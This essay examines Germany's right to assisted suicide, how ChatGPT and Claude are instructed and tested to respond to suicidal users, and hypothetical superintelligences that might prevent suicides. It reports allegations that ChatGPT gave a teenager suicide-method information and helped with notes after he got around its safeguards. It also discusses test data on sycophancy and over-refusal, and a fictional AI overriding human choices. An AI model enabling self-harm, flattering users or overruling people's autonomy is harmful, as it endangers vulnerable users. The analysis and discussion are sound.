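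The judges held that when people want to die because their care is bad, the state must deal with the bad care rather than take away the option of dying. This is the right answer for a government, but it may take years to help anyone. Until then, the German conditions offer less protection than a requirement of irremediable suffering. Amir Farsoud, the Ontario man who asked for assisted dying because he was losing his home, would have known his alternatives, even though they were bad, so he might have met all four conditions if his wish had lasted and no other home was available.

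No one has to assist in a suicide. A doctor may refuse for reasons of conscience, and the patient can't demand a replacement. The right is therefore mainly a right not to be interfered with. The court extended it to helpers because it would otherwise be of little use to a person who needs help.

But the judges also required that people have a realistic way to use the right. These two principles would conflict if every doctor refused. The state would then have to remove legal obstacles, such as professional bans and perhaps some of the rules on controlled drugs, but it could not order anyone to help. In a University of Halle survey described in Berliner Morgenpost's *Immer mehr Menschen suchen Hilfe beim Suizid*, however, only about a third of doctors said they would refuse, while a third would assist and a third were unsure.

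### Six years without a law

Parliament has not passed any of the rules the court said it could. Two bills competed in 2023, and neither won a majority. Buschow reports in *Sterbehilfe* that the bills had much in common but differed in how strict the procedure would be. According to the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, one bill would have kept Section 217, with an exception for people who decide freely, and would have made it a crime to advertise assistance.

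MPs who had backed rival bills then formed a new group and hoped to introduce a joint bill in the first half of 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Suizidhilfe in Deutschland* reports that the German Jurists' Conference, a large lawyers' association, also called for a law in September. In late October there was still no law, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fachgesellschaften formulieren Leitlinien für Suizidassistenz* (2026).

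The number of assisted suicides has grown quickly. The German Society for Humane Dying (DGHS), which arranges assistance for its members, counted 120 in 2021 and 419 in 2023, according to Korzilius (2024), and nearly 900 in 2025. Germany's three large associations together reported at least 1,288 in 2025, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Sterbehilfe in Deutschland*, up from about 350 in 2021. Other providers publish no figures.

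Based on reported cases, about one in 800 deaths in Germany is an assisted suicide, while about one in 100 deaths in Oregon occurs under its much narrower law. So a broad right doesn't by itself lead to large numbers. Germany may still catch up, since its practice is newer and growing faster.

The number of suicides in Germany, including assisted ones, rose by 9.3% in 2025 to 11,334. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung, assisted suicide probably accounts for much of the recent increase. It can hardly account for all of it, because the total rose by about 960 in a single year and the DGHS alone had already arranged 419 cases two years earlier. The official statistics don't list assisted suicides separately, so nobody can say with confidence whether legal assistance has changed the number of other suicides.

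#### Doctors who misjudge a patient

Germany has no special law on assisted suicide, so ordinary criminal law applies when someone helps a person who was not deciding freely. A court can treat the helper as having killed her. German courts have convicted doctors who helped people the judges considered unable to decide freely. In a brochure, the DGHS (2026) argues that existing laws are enough to punish abuses and that Germany doesn't need a separate law.

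Punishment may make doctors more careful, but like the Dutch reviews, it comes after the patient has died, and it happens only if somebody investigates. Before the 2015 ban, one association's checks were often hard for outsiders to follow. Its chairman told the constitutional court that a doctor looked for signs of limited capacity, but the judges found that the association had helped people with physical or mental illnesses without checking their medical records. A prosecutor would have trouble reconstructing such a patient's state of mind.

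Klaus Reinhardt, president of the German Medical Association, has described a man with treatable depression who died with the help of an assisted-dying association. "That should never have happened," he said, according to finanzen.at's *Ärztepräsident begrüßt Neuanlauf zur Regelung der Sterbehilfe* (2025). Reinhardt wants safeguards to ensure that a wish to die is free and lasting. Under the German test, treatable depression rules out assistance only if it impairs the person's will, so his example doesn't by itself show that anyone broke the rules.

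#### The 2026 guideline

On 22 October 2026, medical societies published their own guideline on requests for assisted suicide. It recommends that at least two people assess whether the patient is deciding freely, with at least four weeks between the assessment interviews. Doctors don't commit a crime by ignoring it. The DGHS helped draft it, but its president, Robert Roßbruch, warns in the press release *Legitimes Anliegen, aber Gefahr, dass Zugangsschranken entstehen* (2026) that an elaborate test of free will could itself become a barrier. The association doesn't plan to change its procedure for now.

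### Whether the test brings the judgment back

In a hypothetical case, Martin, a healthy 66-year-old retired surveyor, says he wants to die because he has never wanted to be old. He doesn't legally have to justify this. But a doctor can hardly find out whether he knows his alternatives, or whether anyone is pressuring him, without asking why he wants to die.

Some answers would give her something to check. If Martin thinks he can't afford a carer, she can go through his pension with him. If his son has been asking about the house, Martin may be under pressure. But his actual answer contains no mistake she could correct. If she finds it so strange that she suspects depression, she has begun to judge his reasons after all.

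Her suspicion is reasonable, since an unusual motive may well make illness more likely. But she should then look for other signs of illness, such as whether he has lost interest in everything or can no longer take in new information. If she finds none and still refuses because she thinks no healthy person would want this, she is treating her rejection of his values as a diagnosis.

The court left some room for this error by requiring a "realistic weighing of the pros and cons". A forecast can be unrealistic, but it is hard to say what would make Martin's dislike of old age unrealistic. The safest reading is that the assessor may correct his forecasts but not how much the predicted outcomes matter to him.

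The judges also allowed parliament to set different standards of proof for people in different circumstances. Martin might have to wait longer than a woman with advanced cancer. I think this is not necessarily an illness requirement, though it looks like one. It is defensible if illness affects only how much evidence he needs. But if no amount of time or conversation could satisfy the assessors, it would amount to a ban on helping healthy people.

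Doctors also have an incentive to favour the sick. A doctor could go to prison for wrongly helping Martin but risks nothing by wrongly refusing him. She will probably prefer patients whose reasons a judge would understand, so illness may matter much more in practice than in the judgment.

Ulla Bonnekoh, writing in hpd's *Prüfen, bis der Zweifel kommt*, would avoid the problem by presuming that people are autonomous. She thinks an assessor needs a specific reason to examine someone, and that the wish to die is not one. She asks for more than the court did. The judges objected to an "irrefutable blanket suspicion" that nobody decides freely, but their objection still allows a suspicion that people can refute. If people who want to die are mistaken about their situation as often as the experts said, it seems reasonable to check everyone at least once.

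### How long a wish must last

The court set no minimum period. The guideline's four weeks are longer than Oregon's 15 days but shorter than the 90 days that Canada requires when death is not near, or the six months that the Dutch completed-life bill would require. Bonnekoh says the guideline's drafters admit that its time limits have no empirical basis.

To illustrate what they would need to know, suppose 100 people ask for help to die. Forty have a settled wish, and the other 60 have a wish that will eventually fade. The table uses invented figures to show how many of the 60 would still want to die after waits of different lengths.

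| Wait | If half the remaining wishes fade every 4 weeks | If half fade every 26 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 30 | 54 |
| 12 weeks | about 8 | about 44 |
| 24 weeks | about 1 | about 32 |

If wishes to die fade quickly, a four-week wait protects 30 people. Extending the wait from 12 weeks to 24 protects only about seven more and makes the other 40 people wait another 12 weeks. If wishes fade slowly, a four-week wait protects just six people, and even a 24-week wait leaves 32 at risk.

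Nobody seems to have measured which column better describes people who apply for assistance. Someone who arranges an assessment has probably got past a crisis that lasts minutes or hours. But a depression can outlast the delay, as it can outlast Belgium's one-month wait, so the assessor still has to recognise the illness.

Roßbruch objects that the time between two interviews is the wrong measure, because someone interviewed twice within a few days may have wanted to die for years, and someone who waits for months may still be badly informed. He also fears that a fixed interval would exclude people in the last stage of an illness. These are good reasons to count earlier evidence, such as letters or conversations with a family doctor, and to shorten the wait for people who are dying, but weaker reasons to have no standard period. Many people will have no such evidence, and an assessor who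 meets them for the first time needs some way to see whether they change their minds.

Roßbruch also asks why people who refuse life-saving treatment don't have to confirm their decision over several weeks. Part of the answer is that treating someone against her will means using force on her body, while making her wait for help to die does not. But either patient may die because of a mistake, so the comparison suggests doctors should check some refusals of treatment more carefully.

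What happens during the wait probably matters more than its length. If Martin spends four weeks at home and hears from nobody, the second interview shows only that waiting didn't change his mind. If he has talked to his family, tried treatment for any low mood and met people who are enjoying their seventies, it shows much more. A superintelligence that could follow his thinking with his consent might need no fixed period, provided it wasn't steering him towards an answer.

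Germany's right to a self-chosen death would remain even if medicine improved, whereas Oregon's might end. People would have to know about the cures before deciding, but they could still refuse them and choose to die.

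## How ChatGPT and Claude treat suicidal users

Unlike people who apply for an assisted suicide in Germany, who have to talk to somebody about it, users of ChatGPT and Claude may never have told another person that they want to die. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. These figures are rough, since OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

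WHO estimates that about 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide in an average week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million users, which can't be true, about 85 of every 86 police visits to those users would be to someone who wasn't about to die. A phone number or a kind reply does such people very little harm, so it makes sense that both companies rely mostly on measures like these.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

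OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Neither users nor outside developers can override rules at the highest level of authority, called root. In the October 2025 version, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule (OpenAI, 2025). It also applies when a user only hints at suicide. In one example, a man who has lost his job and can't pay his rent asks where to buy an everyday object that he could use to harm himself. ChatGPT is supposed to respond to the danger and not answer the shopping question.

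A user can't get around the ban by giving good reasons. Someone who met all four of the German court's conditions would get the same refusal as someone who decided to die five minutes ago. Treating these two users alike is easier to defend for a chatbot than for a state, because a chatbot's refusal to help doesn't stop anyone, and a chatbot can't examine a patient or check her records.

OpenAI also gives instructions on tone. ChatGPT should acknowledge the person's feelings, offer crisis contacts where appropriate and stay in the conversation. OpenAI considers it a mistake to coldly hand over a hotline number, change the subject or tell the user that there are many great things in life to live for. So ChatGPT is meant to offer help but do very little persuading. These instructions have a lower level of authority than the ban, so a user can ask for a different tone but can't switch off the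 ban.

Another example, though not about suicide, shows how far OpenAI wants the model to go on its own initiative. A stranger is hanging around outside a user's home at night and won't leave. ChatGPT should advise the user to call the emergency services, but OpenAI marks the answer as "Overstepping" if ChatGPT announces that it is contacting the police itself. This user would probably be glad to see the police, and most suicidal users presumably wouldn't be, so calling them unasked looks even worse in a suicide case. But the frightened user can also phone for help herself, while someone in a suicidal crisis may not be able to. The example therefore doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do about suicide, and under the same part of the Model Spec, it should try to prevent imminent harm. In practice, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't reporting cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect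 for users' privacy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company gives users so much freedom. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The German judges had a similar reason for not letting the state rate people's motives for suicide. OpenAI has still made one such judgment here, since its ban applies regardless of the user's motives. It says it imposes such rules only where it thinks the whole range of users and developers needs them.

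#### Later versions

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the models should refuse to join role play about self-harm or to help a teenager conceal harm, and should encourage teenagers at risk to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document was now organised around five values, including minimising harm and supporting human agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the levels of authority basically unchanged. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reversed its position on suicide. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*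 reports that the company admits its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

In a new passage relevant to retrospective endorsement, OpenAI says the model should consider what a user might think on reflection and help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as if the user had already decided it. Suppose a model were 95% sure that a suicidal woman would be grateful in a year if it overruled her. Under this principle, it could tell her so and perhaps explain why, but it couldn't treat its prediction of her gratitude as permission. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The principle is much harder to accept when the mistake would be fatal, and the rule about preventing imminent harm may well take priority in that case.

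### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, relies less on fixed rules. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Claude should generally favour his autonomy.

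Anthropic clearly doesn't mean that last sentence to cover suicide, even though suicide is legal in most countries. Whenever someone's life is at risk, Claude should at least refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the company using Claude has told it to stick to other topics. None of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions concerns suicide, so Claude's refusal to help with a suicide depends on the judgment Anthropic has trained into it. This leaves more room for unusual cases, but also for error.

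Anthropic says in a post on users' wellbeing that it trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers, which it defines partly from the preferences of real people and partly from its own view of Claude's character. Claude should respond with compassion and point people towards a helpline, a professional, or a trusted friend or relative.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, a second, much smaller AI model scans conversations for signs that someone may need support. When it finds them, a banner appears with ways to reach a trained person. The contacts come from ThroughLine, a company that lists helplines in more than 170 countries. The scanner also flags fiction about suicide, so some novelists will see a banner they don't need, but this does very little harm.

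### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide at 29. Months later, her parents discovered that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that Harry repeatedly urged Sophie to seek professional help and gave her a good deal of sensible advice. Sophie was also seeing a human therapist, but hid her suicidal thoughts from that therapist. Near the end, she asked Harry to help improve the note she was leaving for her parents.

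Reiley argues that ChatGPT helped her daughter Sophie hide how ill she was, because it kept her confidences when a human therapist would have had to act. She doesn't claim that it killed Sophie. Her criticism is serious, although acting might not have helped. A therapist who learns of a suicide plan may have the patient detained, and the Allegheny results suggest that this can do harm. Some people may confide in a chatbot because it can't have them detained, and they might tell no one if companies gave it that power.

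Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. In a court filing in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it. Both sides' main claims about the conversations could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and later give harmful answers. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*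 (Curry, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides. A complaint gives only one side's version, so these cases can't show how often such failures happen.

The two deaths raise different problems. If the Raines' allegations are true, ChatGPT did what OpenAI forbids, and the remedy is to make the model follow its rules. Harry seems to have roughly followed the rules, apart from helping with the note, and Sophie still died. Even if Harry had followed them more closely, her parents and therapist wouldn't have learned what she was planning.

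OpenAI has made changes relevant to both problems. In October 2025 it added a root-level section to the Model Spec that discourages the model from isolating users from other people or making them emotionally dependent on it. It also trains ChatGPT to connect warning signs from different points in a conversation, so that it can treat a request as dangerous even if the request looks ordinary by itself. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT.

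### Trusted Contact and consent given in advance

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets a user name someone for ChatGPT to alert if it detects a serious safety risk. This is the closest either company comes to offering what Reiley wanted, because it lets another person know about the risk.

In an invented example, Nadia is 34 and has had two severe depressions. In June, while she is well, she names her brother as her contact. In November she tells ChatGPT that she is planning to die, and it alerts him. She may be furious, but she consented, so the alert arguably isn't paternalism. Unlike the contractualist case for a short delay, the case for alerting him doesn't depend on guessing what she would have agreed to.

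Her consent is also more informed than most people's would be, because she knows from experience how her depressions affect her judgment. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her support groups had asked for this kind of option. Many of them have survived attempts or still struggle with suicidal thoughts, and they wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

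#### Whether Nadia can change her mind

Suppose that in November Nadia tells ChatGPT not to contact her brother after all. Mowshowitz discusses a milder version of this problem, in which a user asks the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. Under the new Model Spec, he can still order them later if he explicitly cancels that instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the instruction hard to undo.

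His argument is much stronger for suicide than for sweets. If Nadia can cancel the alert in one sentence during a crisis, it protects her only when she doesn't think of cancelling it. A reasonable compromise would let her remove her brother at any time but make the change take effect a few days later. She would keep control, and the alert would stay in place through a crisis that lasted a few hours.

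Canada's bill on advance requests for assisted dying seems to lead to the opposite answer, since a person who is now content would not be eligible, whatever she asked for earlier. The answers differ because a mistake would do far more harm under the bill. If Nadia's brother gets an alert she no longer wanted, she faces an awkward conversation, but if a doctor acts on an outdated request to die, the patient loses the rest of a life she was enjoying.

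Nadia has also agreed only to let her brother know, not to a visit from the police. He may well call them anyway, because frightened relatives often do. An alert that leads to a five-day detention could do her more harm than good, so the message to her brother should probably suggest that he phone her or go and sit with her, and tell him when an emergency call is necessary.

#### People the feature misses

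Nadia also has to know that the trusted contact feature exists. In September 2026 NPR reported that neither its reporter nor her editor, both ChatGPT users, had ever received a notice about it. A colleague created a new account, and the app let her choose a voice but didn't mention a trusted contact. When she asked the voice assistant about the feature, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson said the feature wasn't available in voice conversations yet, and that ChatGPT "may" recommend it when someone who is typing shows signs of suicidal thoughts and significant distress. She described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

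By then it may be too late for many people. Someone who may act within minutes, as many of the Innsbruck patients did, is unlikely to go through a settings menu. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thinks offering the feature to everyone before any emergency would be ideal. This would be easy and take users a few seconds at sign-up.

Better publicity won't get everyone to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. A man who believes that has a strong reason not to name his wife. Lockman also doubts that a chatbot can help someone choose the right contact the way a trained therapist does. Someone with no close friends can't use the feature, and someone with a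 violent partner could be worse off for choosing the wrong person.

People with a settled wish to die will mostly avoid Trusted Contact too. Unlike a bridge barrier, which blocks everyone, it only affects people who at some point wanted to be stopped. That makes it easy to justify, but it also means the people it reaches are probably not those at greatest risk.

### How well the chatbots do on tests

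OpenAI and Anthropic both test how their models respond to users in crisis. Anthropic published the results below for models it released in 2025. Each figure is the share of responses that Anthropic considered appropriate. The results are out of date for Claude, but the differences between the tests are still informative.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
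| A longer simulated conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

In the first test, the model receives one message, such as a request for suicide methods from someone in crisis. Anthropic also used harmless messages, such as ones about suicide prevention research, to check whether the models were too cautious. Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand of the harmless messages.

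In the second test, the user reveals more as the conversation goes on, and the model has to ask sensible questions and offer help without being overbearing. For the third, Anthropic used conversations that users had shared with it, including some that older models had handled badly. The new model reads the old replies as its own and has to change course.

The older Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on the first test but failed in nearly half of the scenarios on the second. Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine both talked to ChatGPT for months, so a single-message test misses the kind of conversation that matters most. Scores can't be compared across rows, since Opus 4.5 did better on the third test than on the second even though Anthropic designed the third to be harder.

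Anthropic also measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time when it took over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, but users sometimes found its disagreement excessive. These conversations weren't mainly about suicide, but the trade-off is relevant because a depressed man who insists that nothing will ever help needs a listener who is warm without agreeing with him.

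OpenAI's tests also showed improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about other mental health problems, the share rose from 27% to 92%. More than 170 mental health experts contributed to the work, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI chose conversations it expected to be hard for the model, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails suicidal users in general.

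Independent researchers have found a different weakness. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky. Between those extremes, where many real conversations probably fall, the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another.

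All of these tests compare the chatbots' answers with what a company or a panel of clinicians considers a good answer. They don't measure whether people who receive such answers are more likely to call a friend, or to be alive a year later. Lockman wants research on such outcomes before she believes Trusted Contact saves lives. OpenAI could start by offering the feature at sign-up to a random half of new users and counting how many enrol. Finding an effect on deaths would be much harder, because OpenAI usually doesn't learn that a user has died.

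### Laws on crisis protocols

American states have begun to require some of these practices by law. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to crisis services. California also requires operators to publish the protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many of these referrals they made.

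The laws require companies only to offer help, not to alert relatives or call the police. They cover companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs or keep up a relationship with the user. It is debatable how far they apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people use as companions.

California's annual count will measure how often chatbots refer people, but a company can raise that number by showing its banner more readily. To learn whether the referrals help, legislators will need to find out how many people contact a crisis service afterwards.

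### Questions about lawful assisted dying

Suppose Ruth, the invented cancer patient in Oregon, asks ChatGPT how to request help to die. OpenAI bans enabling self-harm, but deaths under Oregon's assisted-dying law do not legally count as suicides, so the wording of the ban doesn't settle her case.

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he could imagine ChatGPT telling a terminally ill user what the law in her country allowed. He was thinking aloud and said he might change his mind, so his answer is weak evidence of what OpenAI has trained its models to do.

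The case for answering Ruth plainly is strong. The conditions are public, and knowing them doesn't give her the means to die. If she follows the advice, she will talk to two doctors, who must check her diagnosis and her capacity and tell her about hospice care. That would protect her better than getting only a hotline number and looking elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't cover questions about drugs or doses, because answering those would let her avoid the doctors.

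The case is harder if the person asking is 24, has been depressed for a year and wants to know about Dutch law. The Dutch centre approves very few requests from people her age and expects a long history of treatment first. Knowing this is useful to her and may even encourage her to try more treatment. But she is at high risk, as the suicides among young Dutch applicants show, so the chatbot should give her these facts and also ask how she is and whether anyone knows she feels this way. Replying only with crisis numbers could teach her that honest questions end the conversation, even if it seems safer.

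Researchers could test the chatbots by asking them the same question on behalf of invented users who differ in age, illness and country. A cancer patient in Oregon should be told the legal procedure for assisted dying, and one in a state without such a law should be told that it isn't available there. Clinicians and lawyers could then rate the answers for accuracy and for whether they missed signs of a crisis. The most revealing test might be a user like Martin, the healthy German who doesn't want to grow old. German law doesn't require him to justify his wish, but a chatbot trained to treat every wish to die as an emergency would probably respond as if he were in crisis.

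## What a superintelligence should do

ChatGPT and Claude can refuse to help a user die by suicide, but they can't physically stop anyone. A superintelligence might be able to prevent every suicide, so its designers would have to decide whether it should. The proposals come from a novel, some forum discussions and a few papers, and nobody seems to have tried any of them on a real system.

### A machine that prevents every death

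The strictest rule appears in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994. A programmer called Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, that must follow the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human being or, "through inaction", allow one to come to harm. Obeying orders comes second and self-preservation third.

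The words "through inaction" turn a ban on harming people into a duty to rescue them. After a gunman attacks a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses Lawrence's order to appear with him in public again. Lawrence is annoyed but also pleased. Then the machine learns to control matter and finds Caroline, a dying 106-year-old woman, in a nearby hospital. It removes her cancer and discovers that she is also old, as everyone else will eventually be unless something stops aging.

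Lawrence tries to add three rules to Prime Intellect's software. They would forbid Prime Intellect to alter a person without permission, interpret the contents of someone's mind to predict what she will do, or use technology to change anyone's surroundings without permission. The software accepts the first two but rejects the third because it conflicts with the rescue already under way, so Prime Intellect can still change people's surroundings without their permission.

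Almost six hundred years later, nobody can die. Williams gives the machine a number for each decision, the harm of acting divided by the harm of not acting, and the machine has to act when that number drops below one. Caroline has a contract under which the machine leaves her in danger until the moment of death and then restores her. The number for that contract is about 1.06, so the machine barely allows even a death that it will undo.

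Caroline breaks the system by arguing with it. Some people have asked the system to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains, and they will never do anything else. She tells it that these people are no longer human, that everyone will eventually end up like them, and that abolishing death will therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. The number for reversing the change falls from 4.6 to 1.12 as she talks. It drops below one after Lawrence agrees with her and asks for the same stimulation.

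Her argument isn't very good, because it assumes that nobody can resist the temptation forever and that nobody ever comes back. But she has found a real gap, which is that Lawrence told the machine to prevent harm without settling what counts as harm or who counts as human. The jacket copy of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* makes the same criticism, that he had not realised "how much harm his super-intelligent creation could perceive". In his essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong.

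A novel can't show how a real AI would behave, but the warning is reasonable, because anyone who permanently bans death has to define death correctly the first time. A participant in one online discussion of this danger guessed that people consciously choosing an AI's values would probably not lock in the strictest rule. That may be right, but Lawrence never chose to do so either, because he was writing a safety rule for a machine that could only talk.

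### Proposals that leave more to the person

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries about temptation. His 2008 essay *Devil's Offers* discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which people can buy almost any change to their own minds. According to a summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers* (MinibearRex, 2013), the essay argues that it is dangerous to live where a single lapse of willpower can leave you with a permanent addiction or a badly edited brain.

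The risk of a fatal lapse grows the longer a person lives. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, the risk is about 6% over 60 years but about 63% over 1,000 years. Short delays, which already matter on a bridge, would therefore matter even more if people did not age.

Years later a reader replied to Yudkowsky that a system should refuse to help people destroy themselves but leave them free to do it by their own efforts. The reader mainly objected that Yudkowsky would stop people from ever deciding otherwise. Another reader asked how the system would recognise a choice terrible enough to refuse. The examples were eternal torture, complete destruction and losing the ability to feel bored, and it isn't obvious what these have in common or whether giving up friendship forever would belong with them.

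Readers also discussed a contract from Wright's novel that lets someone else "use force, if necessary", to keep the signer away from addictions and harmful changes to her own mind. This is a much stronger version of Trusted Contact, and one reader objected that the signer can cancel it. Another character in the novel made his commitment permanent by altering his brain so that his values would never change. Someone who did that to guard against suicide could never correct a mistake in the values she started with.

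A few people want to protect the right to die for machines as well as humans. One forum writer proposed that any thinking machine should be as able to end its own existence as the average adult human. Critics pointed out that nobody can yet say whether a computer crash is a suicide. The writer also noticed that the machine's right would shrink if people became less able to end their own lives, and responded by treating the right to die as equal in importance to the right to live.

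*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) makes the clearest recent case for deferring to people's choices. It proposes training an AI on the idea that our universe is a simulation run to learn from human lives, and that its operator would end it, and the AI with it, if those lives stopped being free and varied. Such an AI would have a selfish reason to protect people's choices as well as their lives. It could offer help to a competent person but could not force it on her, even to save her life. If it couldn't find out what someone wanted because she was unconscious or in shock, it would help, since she could refuse later if she lived.

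Habdank's emergency rule is sensible whatever one thinks of the simulation. It gives a stranger in a crisis a short delay without assuming that she will be grateful. It also resembles Feinberg's idea of sovereignty, because the limit on the AI doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more capable. But Habdank hasn't trained this worldview into any model, and he admits that a superintelligence might reject it. He discusses people who refuse help to stay alive, but doesn't say what the AI should do when a person asks for help to die.

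Yudkowsky suggested a different standard in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. If you choose box A because you wrongly think it contains a diamond that is actually in box B, then in a sense you want box B. If a man wants to die because he wrongly believes his pain is incurable, then in the same sense he wants a cure.

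Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI follow the wishes people would have if they knew more works well for mistakes about facts. It gives the AI no reason to stop a man who would still want to die if he knew everything. But Yudkowsky meant the AI to follow the wishes of humanity as a whole, and a better-informed humanity might want a rule that overrides this man. Somebody has to decide whose better-informed wishes count before we can use the proposal to determine whether the AI should defer to him.

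### If prediction were nearly perfect

Cholbi's first condition for intervening is that the person is likely to die unless someone steps in. Doctors can rarely show this. A superintelligence might show it easily, and might also predict who would later be glad to have survived.

Suppose 1,000 people want to die. If somebody stopped them all, 900 would later be glad and 100 never would. Someone who can't tell them apart has a strong case for stopping everyone for a while. A system that classified each group with 99% accuracy would stop 891 of the 900 and only one of the 100. It would leave the other 108 people alone, nine of whom would have been glad to live. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in a hundred of the people it left alone would have been glad to live.

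Better prediction therefore strengthens the case for stopping most suicidal people but weakens it for the rest. The argument for erring on the side of life depended on being unable to tell the two groups apart. A soft paternalist with a very accurate system might detain far fewer people than a hospital does now, but she would still have to accept that some people would die because the system wrongly left them alone.

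A superintelligence can also affect whether its forecast of gratitude comes true. Suppose it predicts that a suicidal woman will be glad in five years that it stopped her. That depends partly on what the system does during those years. If it plans to cure her back pain and help her find friends, her prospects improve, but it could offer her that help now and see whether she still wants to die. If the forecast is good only because the system plans to alter her feelings without asking, the forecast isn't evidence that she would accept the plan.

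The system would have to report the conditions along with the number, because "She will be glad" might mean almost anything without them. "She will probably be glad if she gets this treatment and nobody pressures her" is useful evidence.

### If treatment always worked

Dutch law and Canada's Carter ruling differ over patients who refuse a treatment that might help. If treatment always worked, this difference would determine whether anyone could qualify for an assisted death. Under the Dutch approach, nobody would qualify, so a law that now permits some deaths would have the same effect as a rule of never allowing suicide. Under Carter, a patient could qualify by firmly refusing a cure, so her suffering would matter much less than her refusal. The middle rule, which allows suicide only in bad circumstances, would turn into one of the other two, and anyone who supports it today as a compromise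 would have to choose between them.

Some suffering might still remain. Chabot's patient had lost both her sons, which no medicine could undo. A superintelligence might find her people who understood her grief, or slowly help her to care about something else. It could also remove the grief directly, which would be treatment if she agreed. But if she refused because she thought the grief was all she had left of her sons, removing it would override one of her deepest values, even if she felt much better afterward.

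When a man refuses treatment and depression may be the reason, a short, effective treatment might let doctors find out. They could relieve the depression for a month, ask him what he wants and let him stop if he chooses. This is a fairly strong argument for one compulsory trial when his judgment is clearly impaired. But the treatment will still be affecting him when he answers, so doctors should choose one that restores his ability to think without making him content with everything.

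### If a system could talk anyone out of it

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results make superhuman persuasion a realistic possibility, but they don't show that an AI could reliably talk someone out of suicide, because donating money is much easier than deciding to live.

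A system that could persuade anyone of anything could produce the gratitude that is meant to justify its intervention. Suppose that when stopping a suicidal person serves her values, there is a 90% chance that she will later be glad. When it doesn't, there is still a 30% chance, because people adapt and want to make sense of what happened. Her gladness then triples the odds that stopping her was right, raising a 50% chance to 75%. But if the system makes everyone it stops glad, the 90% and 30% both become 100%. Her gladness is then no evidence that stopping her was right, and the chance stays at 50%.

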